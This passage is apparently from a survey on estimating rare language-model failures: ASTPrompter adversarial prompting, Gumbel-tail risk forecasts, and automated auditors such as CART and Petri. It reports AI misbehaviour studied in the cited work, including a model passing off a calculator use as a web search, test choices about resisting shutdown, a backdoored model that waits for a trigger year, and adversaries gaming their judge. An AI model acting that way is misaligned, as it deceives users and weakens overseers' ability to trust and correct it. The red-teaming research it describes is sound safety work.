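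The original AST reward favors the most likely path among those that fail. ASTPrompter's reward trades failure against likelihood, so the result depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the paper, they were α = 1, ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. With these weights, a passage that turns a certainly safe exchange into a certainly unsafe one gains 1.5 points. Log-perplexity would have to rise by 15 to cancel that gain, making each token about three million times less probable. With γ = 1, a rise of 1.5 would be enough, making each token only 4.5 times less probable. The adversary could then score higher with fluent, harmless text than with a failure.

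The combined score, U(passage and reply), covers cases where the passage and reply are harmless separately but unsafe together. It can also give the adversary part of the reward for failure when its own passage is unsafe, even if the tested model's reply is harmless. In aircraft testing, by contrast, a disturbance such as a pilot's manoeuvre can't be a collision on its own.

### Training the adversary

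The adversary starts as a copy of the tested model, which stays fixed. In each round of a training conversation, the adversary writes two passages and the tested model continues from each. The reward determines which passage was better. Both branches then continue, so three rounds produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 comparisons from one opening.

The training method, *identity preference optimisation*, makes the better passage in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. It uses only the order of the two passages, not how much their rewards differ. It also limits how far the adversary can move from the original model, which helps keep its writing fluent. The researchers then collect new conversations with the updated adversary and repeat the process. They don't need a list of prompts already known to cause failures.

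### Design and results

The openings came from 3,103 Reddit samples. The researchers reserved 30% for testing and removed any opening that the judge rated more likely unsafe than safe, so that the adversary rather than the opening would cause the failures.

Most experiments used Llama-3.1 8B, and others used Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and the smaller TinyLlama. All were *untuned*, meaning they had been trained to predict text but not yet to answer requests or refuse harmful ones. Hardy and colleagues chose such models because they wanted examples for making models safer at that early stage. They cite evidence that models learn better from low-perplexity text.

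They compared ASTPrompter with four other sources of passages:

- an untuned copy of the model, which is random testing from the model's own distribution
- a model trained on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts used to test for toxic output
- the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set (BAD), which people wrote to provoke unsafe replies
- AdvPrompter, which retrains an adversary on its own successful attacks.

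On Llama-3.1 8B, Hardy and colleagues report a success rate 5.1 times higher than existing approaches, with inputs 2.1 times as likely. The second figure is probably a ratio of perplexities, which is how they measured likelihood. If so, it applies to each token, and a 50-token passage would be about 10¹⁶ times as likely. Across the four tested models, the adversary's passages led to unsafe text between 22% and 75.8% of the time. Adversaries trained against one model also worked on the others without retraining.

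The earlier version of the paper shows in more detail what transfers. It used Detoxify, a classifier of toxic language, as the judge, and each result came from a single training run. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1 8B as the tested model. The perplexities are converted from the paper's average log-perplexities.

| Source of the passages | Toxic replies | Perplexity of the passages |
|---|---|---|
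| Untuned Llama-3.1 8B | 2.2% | 24 |
| ASTPrompter, trained against Llama-3.1 8B | 8.0% | 16 |
| Model trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 14.0% | 41 |
| BAD, written by people | 9.0% | 135 |
| ASTPrompter, trained against GPT-2 | 45.4% | 139 |

The adversary trained against Llama more than tripled the rate of toxic replies, using text that was more predictable than Llama's own. But three of the other sources produced more toxic replies. The most successful by far was an adversary trained against GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Its passages also caused failures in Llama, but they lost the likelihood they had under GPT-2 and were about as unlikely under Llama as the human-written ones.

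### Success against likelihood

Testers can change γ to choose between finding more failures and finding likelier ones. The earlier version also removed parts of the reward in turn, using GPT-2 as both the adversary and the model being tested.

| Reward used in training | Toxic replies | Passage and reply toxic together | Perplexity of the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.7% | 4.1% | 22 |
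| All three terms | 33.3% | 85.9% | 22 |
| Without the likelihood term | 74.9% | 93.4% | 53 |
| Without the combined score | 4.5% | 9.0% | 16 |

The likelihood term kept the passages as predictable as untrained text, at the cost of more than half of the toxic replies.

Without the combined score, the search nearly failed. Hardy and colleagues think this is because toxic replies are too rare at first to learn from. The combined score rewards the adversary for moving towards toxic subjects before the tested model has said anything toxic, much as the distance between two aircraft guides a search before any collision. The same table shows a drawback. With the full reward, passage and reply were toxic together in 85.9% of cases, but the reply alone was toxic in only 33.3%. The toxicity therefore depended on what the adversary had written in at least half of all cases, and it is somewhat unfair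 to count these as failures of the tested model.

### Likely for the model, or likely from a user?

The tested model's own probability suits some of the researchers' aims well. A filter that rejects improbable input computes the same quantity, so low-perplexity text will get past it. The measure also suits an untuned model that continues a document by itself, because p(passage) is then the chance that the model would write the passage unprompted. A likely failure is therefore one the model could reach without an adversary.

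Finding failures that arise in ordinary use is harder, because in ordinary use people write the passages. The ACAS X tests used a statistical model of flight that was built from radar data and independent of the system under test. ASTPrompter has no such model of what users write, so it takes its base distribution from the tested model.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, provide a way to check how much this matters. They trained a model, UserLM-8b, on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. On messages from people outside the training data, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 5.6, while untuned Llama 3 8B, from which they had trained it, had a perplexity of 98.3. At these averages, the untuned model would give each token a probability about 17.6 times lower than UserLM-8b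 would, and a 20-token message a probability about 10²⁵ times lower.

Part of the gap may arise because the untuned model had little training on text laid out as a chat. An untuned Llama with only one billion parameters had a perplexity of 37.7, although larger models normally predict text better. But training on user messages lowered the small model's perplexity to 8.3, so the gap is large for that model too.

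If a model underestimated the probability of every user message by the same factor per token, and the messages were equally long, the ranking of failures would not change. But the errors are likely to be uneven. Naous and colleagues point out that real users make spelling mistakes, leave out details and phrase requests oddly. Such messages are common, but a language model may assign them low probability, so the ASTPrompter reward would score them lower than polished prose. If an assistant mishandles garbled questions about medication, that failure could be very common and this search would still rank it as unlikely.

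The base distribution also changes with the model. Suppose training a model to avoid slurs lowers the probability it assigns them wherever they appear. A new search would then rate messages containing slurs as less likely than before, although users would write them just as often. Lee and colleagues could compare ACAS X and TCAS fairly because they exposed both to the same pilots, but testers couldn't use these likelihoods to compare two language models that way.

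### Dividing by length

AST adds up the log-probabilities of all the disturbances, whereas ASTPrompter averages them over the tokens. A 10-token passage with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of about 10⁻¹³, and a 40-token passage with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰. ASTPrompter gives the longer passage the better likelihood score, even though the shorter one is about 10²⁷ times more probable.

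The score is divided by length because every extra token lowers the total probability, so an undivided score would push the adversary towards very short passages. The division doesn't change the order of passages of equal length, but when lengths vary, it makes the reward favour fluency at each step over the probability of the whole passage. The reward can also favour repetition, which is easy to predict. The most predictable passage in the GPT-2 tests had a perplexity of 1.01, so GPT-2 could predict almost every token in it.

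### One judge for training and scoring

Llama Guard 3 supplies the reward during training and also decides which test cases count as failures. If it wrongly rates a harmless phrase as unsafe, the adversary is rewarded for producing that phrase, and the test then counts the result as a failure. In random testing, the same error would affect only the few cases where the phrase happened to occur. An adversary trained on this reward will produce the phrase more often, and experts who review the findings will have to sort out the false alarms.

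In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that Detoxify is biased towards profanity and poor at spotting toxicity that isn't explicit. Profanity was also one of the main strategies their adversaries learned, along with sexual content and political topics. This suggests that the adversaries may have been exploiting the judge, but it doesn't prove it, because swearing may well lead an untuned model to swear back. A second judge that had no part in training, or people reading a random sample of the failures, could show how many were genuine.

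The choice of judge also affects what the search looks for. Hardy and colleagues note that whether a text is harmful depends on its social and political context and on who reads it, which an automatic score largely ignores. The method can use any numerical score, so testers could replace the judge without changing the rest of the method.

### Untuned models and deployed assistants

People mostly use assistants that developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hardy and colleagues left such models to future work. An adversary that succeeds by steering a Reddit thread towards an ugly subject may fail against an assistant that treats the thread as a message to answer.

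The failures are also far rarer in deployed assistants. Untuned Llama gave a toxic reply in 2.2% of turns, so a tester would see one in about 45 random attempts. In their study replaying old conversations through new models, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's harassment rules in 63 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies and its extremism rules in fewer than 5. The definitions and judges differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that ASTPrompter's tests were much easier than a search for the failures that remain in a finished product. AST was designed for failures that random testing hardly ever finds, and the published results don't show whether ASTPrompter can find those.

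### Base distributions from real conversations

Testers could keep the ASTPrompter search and replace its likelihood term with the probability from a model of users, such as UserLM-8b. The ranking would then reflect what people type, but the model has to imitate users well. When Naous and colleagues used UserLM-8b to play the user in mathematics and coding conversations, GPT-4o solved 57.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, because assistants tend to play users who are too clear and cooperative.

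A user model can also write like a person but fail to pursue a goal as a person would. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) examined failed conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an assistant completes tasks for a customer. When real people played the customer, 61% of conversations succeeded, and the user was to blame for 21% of the failures. When UserLM played the customer, only 22% succeeded, and the simulated user was to blame for 75% of the failures. After the researchers set aside failures caused by the user or the test environment, the success rates were much closer, at 75% and 70%. A search guided by such a model would need a rule for assigning blame, as the searches for car crashes did.

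Developers with access to real conversations can avoid modelling users, at least for ordinary testing. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations drawn at random from ChatGPT traffic and used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Over three releases and 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For the types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the right direction 84% of the time. Among the types where they could compare the two methods, replayed conversations gave the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused failures before.

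Some of the forecasts had large errors. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product. If the set-up had matched perfectly, the largest error from using an older model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. For this kind of chat, those conversations therefore seem to be a reasonable base distribution for testing the next model. However, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall, because many of the rates hardly changed.

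Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks as for other types. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, so those conversations contain little work of that kind.

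Replaying a random sample of conversations is still random testing, so it needs a very large sample to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling but leave it to future work. Reweighting the results is simple when testers choose among recorded conversations, because they know how much more often they picked each one than random sampling would have. A search that writes new messages also needs an estimate of how likely real users are to send them, and getting one from a log of past conversations requires a model of those users.

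## Forecasting rare language-model behaviour from small samples

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries before release, but users can send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst failures among those billions from the small test set, even when the model had passed every test. They measured how close each test query came to causing a failure, then extrapolated from the closest ones. Their method involved no search, unlike that of O'Kelly and colleagues, who estimated crash rates by searching for dangerous traffic and reweighting the results.

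### Elicitation probability

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that each got a harmless answer may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in 50. A pass/fail test gives them the same result, although the second was much more likely to fail.

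*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tests five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1 8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it was sampled 10,000 times per question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. Some of these may be mistakes by the judge model, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of questions. But Olmo-3 7B had a flagged answer to only 17.9% of the questions. If the judge errs about equally often with both models, its mistakes can explain at most 17.9 percentage points of Llama's 74%.

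If the unwanted behaviour is one particular sentence, testers can calculate its elicitation probability exactly from the model's token probabilities. This takes one pass through the model, without generating the sentence. If many different answers count as failures, testers have to estimate the probability by sampling answers and counting the failures.

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk.

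| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |

If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million but the aggregate risk is 63%. Repeating a query also adds to the risk, and one with an elicitation probability of 2% has an even chance of causing a failure within about 35 attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the related problem of predicting success over many attempts at the same prompts from a few attempts at each.

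### The Gumbel-tail forecast

The worst-query risk among n queries is roughly the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches. With 1,000 test queries, testers can observe the probability that one query in 100 reaches, but they have to extrapolate to estimate the probability that one in 100,000 reaches. Jones and colleagues extrapolate in five steps.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
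2. Rank the scores of the m test queries, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries score at least as high as the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of queries above score ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.
5. Convert the score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

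In the fourth step, ln(1/n) equals −ln n, so the line becomes −ln n = aψ + b. Subtracting b and dividing by a gives

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

Jones and colleagues' paper prints this formula with −b instead of +b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line before it in the paper. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct sign.

Putting this score into the fifth step gives −ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a). Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by 10^(1/a), which is less than one. The same factor applies to base-10 logarithms, so the forecast is easy to do by hand.

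Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the minimum probability has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast reduces it by another third of its current value each time the fraction of queries shrinks by a further factor of ten.

| Share of queries | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability reached |
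|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (observed) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% (observed) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60, or 1.7% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such queries would have well under a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a failure. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the same line gives a worst-query risk of about 1.7% and an aggregate risk of roughly 10%.

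The forecast depends on the line staying straight. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, shows that the maxima of many random quantities approach one of three distributions. Under one of these, the *Gumbel distribution*, each equal rise in score divides the share of queries above it by about the same factor, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to behave this way mainly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers add computing power. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but tests are needed to show whether it works.

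### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. The researchers counted one fixed sentence giving that answer as the failure. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

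They compared the Gumbel-tail forecast with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from tests on multiple-choice questions.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
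| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and one of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal in 72%, and a low forecast gives false reassurance. When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all the set sizes. For the average error to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

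The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal's error barely changed. The ten highest of 1,000 scores lie further into the tail than the ten highest of 100, so they are probably a better guide to the tail's shape.

Defining failure as one fixed sentence is unrealistic, because a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest in deployment. When the highest probability was below 50% in testing but above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. However, these deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and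 an answer can contain a key term without giving instructions that would work.

Checking that would take an expert, and 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries makes a million answers. Since only the ten highest scores determine the line, Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early from queries unlikely to produce one of those scores. An expert could then read answers to the most dangerous queries and skip most of the rest.

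In the multiple-choice tests, the queries were 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a particular job. In each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between an acceptable action and one such as gaining power or resisting a shutdown. The Gumbel-tail method had half the log-normal method's error on single questions, but the two did about equally well on combined scores for sets of ten questions. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

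### Dividing a red-teaming budget

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. With a fixed budget, a tester might use Claude 3.5 Haiku to write many attacks, or the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a tenth to a hundredth as many. Jones and colleagues used a small sample from each model to forecast which option would produce the single most dangerous query.

The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time, so the gain was modest. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, so many of their mistakes had small consequences.

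### Extrapolation against search

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared search and extrapolation on very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a chosen token as the most likely next token, given random inputs from a fixed probability distribution. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, and these lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

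The search methods altered the input tokens to make the chosen output token more likely, then used importance sampling to correct for the bias this introduced. The main extrapolation method worked on the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally. It split the activations from each ordinary input into a part that makes the chosen token more likely and a remainder, then paired parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and some may produce the token even if none of the inputs did.

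Search gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches beat random testing. But search can fail completely, for example when a model misbehaves only if a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled code that nobody can predict without computing it) has one particular value. Finding such an input would take impossibly long, but an estimator based on the model's mechanism could treat the hash as random and calculate the probability directly. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that examining a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases than black-box testing.

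The advantage of search also depended partly on information that testers wouldn't have, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before comparing them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that without this adjustment, search often estimates exactly zero for the rarest outputs because it finds no input that produces them. The extrapolation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because the parts it recombines aren't independent.

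Parulekar and Liu instead used *multilevel splitting*, which approaches a rare event in stages. At each stage, the program keeps the cases closest to the event, copies them and varies the copies. If each stage keeps a tenth of the cases, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. They applied this to activations rather than text. Their method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better, because its errors were usually overestimates.

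Later work has applied search to larger models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used multilevel splitting on prompts, without access to the models' internals. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. But they used a formula to turn random numbers into the tokens of each prompt, and a different formula can give a very different probability. The researchers describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as failure rates in use.

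*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied the cross-entropy method to school mathematics problems, using about 100,000 versions of each that differed in names and numbers. The method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random testing for the same precision, because the failures were concentrated in particular versions. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. However, the method needs actual failures to guide its search, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem that failed too rarely to measure. The Gumbel-tail forecast can start from queries that have never failed, if testers can measure the queries' elicitation probabilities.

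Extrapolation also avoids deliberately provoking failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn could be dangerous if the failures are severe enough. But it gives developers only a numerical estimate, with no example of the failure to study. A search supplies examples, although Jones and colleagues point out that some may be too improbable ever to occur in use. Where provoking failures is safe, testers have good reason to use both methods.

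### When the sample doesn't contain the danger

The ten highest scores determine the slope, so a small change in one of them can change the forecast a lot. In the worked example, the top 0.1% of 1,000 queries is a single query. If the level observed there had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would have been 0.03% instead of 1.7%. The uncertainty grows as the forecast extrapolates further. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is extrapolation by a factor of a million.

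The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Replayed conversations, which Williams and colleagues used to forecast failure rates, would be a natural source, but even real traffic changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although product updates may explain part of this. Attackers also change their queries as they learn what works, and the Gumbel-tail method does not account for this.

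Wording alone can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks* used another model to rephrase each harmful question 25 times, with no attempt to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous wording. The paper then used estimates for 30% of the rephrased questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because versions of the same question could appear in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

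A separate cluster of dangerous queries can make the forecast far too low even when the distributions match. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual attack that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such attack, and the other queries' scores would not reveal it. The forecast for 100,000 queries might still be 1.7%, but about ten of them would use the attack, so the true worst-query risk would be close to 100%.

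Schwarzer and Niekum found evidence of serious underestimates with real users' messages. They took WildChat messages marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In Jones and colleagues' tests, forecasts were more often too high, probably because one model had written all of the misuse queries in those tests from the same instructions, so the queries were more alike than messages from many different people.

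Schwarzer and Niekum attribute forecast errors to chance variation in the top scores, a line that bends beyond the sample, and rare kinds of query missing from the sample. With ten points, the usual way of ranking scores means that chance errors tend to be overestimates. Missing kinds of query lower the forecast, and no choice of line can correct for them if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

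One remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, researchers repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to bring the forecast from the test set closer to the highest scores in the deployment set. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and only 0.32% of the queries were optimised attacks, so most test sets of 44 queries contained none. Training reduced the average squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

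The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. Without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking adjustments that would raise a query's risk. The training set must also be as large as the deployment it imitates. It must include the rare attacks, so the method can't prepare a model for kinds of attack nobody has collected yet.

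## Automated auditors and incident replay for language-model agents

The Gumbel-tail forecast deals with one answer to one query. An agent, a language model that can run commands, edit files and use websites, may take hundreds of steps on a task, and its behaviour at step 150 can depend on something it read at step 20. Its tester has to supply the request, the files and the error messages, and play the other people the agent meets. Somebody then has to read the *transcript*, the record of what the agent wrote and did, to decide whether it failed. Testers can have another language model, the *auditor*, create the agent's surroundings and a judge model assess the transcript.

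### How CART chooses the next test

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe an adaptive version of this arrangement from Microsoft Research. One round has five steps.

1. The program picks one of 12 kinds of risk, such as an agent taking more permissions than its task requires. It also picks a strategy, such as putting the target under time pressure, and often a related case from an existing test set.
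2. The auditor, which the researchers call the Challenger, writes a test from these choices and the record of earlier rounds.
3. The target answers. If it is an agent, it acts through mock tools that return fixed results and affect nothing outside the test.
4. The judge decides whether the target failed and gives its reasons.
5. The program saves the result, which influences the choices in later rounds.

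Choosing a risk category to test is a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing between the speed limit and the engine limit in falsification. CART solves it with *Thompson sampling*. For each category, with f failures in n tests so far, the program draws a random number from Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), the distribution of plausible failure rates given those results. It then tests the category with the highest draw.

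Suppose one category has failed 10 of 40 tests and another has passed both of its tests. The second category's failure rate is still so uncertain that this category gets the higher draw 41% of the time. If it had passed all of 40 tests, it would get the higher draw about once in 4,400 times.

### What replaces miss distance and likelihood

In the ACAS X tests, the distance between two aircraft showed which harmless runs had come closest to a collision. CART has no comparable measure of how close a passed test came to failure. Its judge scores each failure by its severity, how far the harm would spread, how easily the failure would recur and how confident the judge is, but every passed test scores zero.

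The Challenger is guided by excerpts from earlier replies and the judge's reasons instead of a distance, so it can detect hesitation before a refusal and try a related situation. This text could be more informative than a distance, but that depends on how well the Challenger uses it.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, also relies on an auditor's reading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues used a version of it at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The tester describes a scenario. The auditor then invents the results of the target's tool calls one turn at a time, so it can respond to what the target has just done.

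| | ACAS X tests | CART | Petri, as AISI used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the disturbances | Random seeds that a tree search picks | A test that the Challenger writes | Tool results that the auditor invents |
| What learns from earlier runs | The tree search | The choice of risk, and the Challenger | Nothing; the scenarios stay fixed |
| Failure event | A near mid-air collision | The judge's verdict | The judge's verdict |
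| Guidance before any failure | Miss distance | Earlier replies and the judge's reasons | The target's behaviour so far in the run |
| Likelihood | Density under a traffic model | Not scored | Not scored |

Neither tool accounts for how likely a test is to arise in ordinary use, so both do falsification rather than adaptive stress testing in the strict sense. The omission matters little for CART's tests of deliberate attacks, but more for agent failures that nobody provoked.

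### Adaptive tests against fixed ones

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with *static replay*, which sends the stored test cases to the target unchanged. They used 76 cases from lists of security risks, 760 from public collections of harmful requests, and 3,254 for agents. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the adaptive tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them, and seven models served as targets.

CART found a higher failure rate than static replay for every target tested with both. The gap was widest for agents, where static replay found almost no failures. Unlike static replay, CART has a capable model, the Challenger, rewrite the tests, and it uses earlier results to guide the rewriting. The comparison doesn't show how much the rewriting and the feedback each contributed. Having the Challenger rewrite the same cases without seeing any results would separate the two effects.

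On the harmful-request cases, static replay gave a higher average risk score than adaptive testing in 8 of 21 comparisons, which covered the three areas of ability where all seven targets could be compared. Some of these differences are small and the numbers of tests per area are unknown, but a developer who dropped the fixed tests could miss known weaknesses. The adaptive search also concentrated on one kind of failure, as Corso and colleagues had seen at the pedestrian crossing. Once it found that agents often failed when a test offered them a malicious tool, it used the largest share of its budget on variations of that failure.

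The choice of Challenger affected the results most. In another experiment, Kimi K2.6 was always the target, and the seven models filled the Challenger and judge roles in all 49 combinations.

| Challenger | Average failure rate | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7–77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3–38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7–34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0–28.8% |
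| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7–27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3–21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 8.1–22.0% |
| None (static replay) | 2.9% | 0–5.5% |

Every test had the same target, so these percentages, like the 18% in the ACAS X tests, measure how often testing found a failure. They can't be used to estimate how often Kimi fails its users, as Zhang and colleagues warn.

With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude judged and 77.0% when Gemini did, yet both judges flagged 4.1% of the same stored replies. The judges' feedback may have steered the two searches towards different weaknesses, or the judges may agree on ordinary replies and disagree on the stranger ones that a search produces. The second would be worse for reviewers, because they would receive the cases on which the judge is least reliable.

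### The reviewer's arithmetic

Expert time is scarce, so it matters how many of the flagged transcripts are real failures. Suppose a judge detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. The table uses invented numbers to compare a million ordinary transcripts with 10,000 from an adaptive search, and assumes that an expert needs ten minutes per transcript.

| | Ordinary use | Adaptive search | Search that has learned to fool the judge |
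|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real failures | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Transcripts flagged | About 10,000 | 545 | 1,400 |
| Real failures among them | 9 | 450 | 450 |
| Expert time per real failure | 185 hours | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |

In ordinary use, harmless transcripts outnumber failures by 100,000 to one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than the nine real failures. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 9 in a million. The search helps mainly by raising the share of failures among the transcripts the judge sees.

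The last column shows the case where the search learns to produce transcripts that the judge mistakes for failures, as ASTPrompter's adversaries may have done. The expert then spends more than two-thirds of their time on false alarms. This is still far better than reading flags from ordinary traffic, but a developer who treated all 1,400 flags as failures would greatly overestimate the number of failures found.

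Search also makes checking the judge practical. By the 3/F rule for failure-free tests, an expert who reads 300 harmless transcripts without finding a false alarm can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 9 in a million would take about 330,000 transcripts. Search also makes missed failures easier to measure. In the middle column, 50 of the 9,455 unflagged transcripts are real failures, so an expert who read 600 of them at random would find about three, whereas ordinary use has only one missed failure among 990,000 transcripts.

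The 450 failures may be versions of only a few faults, so testers should group them before an expert reads them, as Humeniuk and colleagues did with collisions. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, Thompson sampling also tests that category less and less because it appears safe, whereas random testing would keep producing examples for an expert to notice.

### How accurate the judges are

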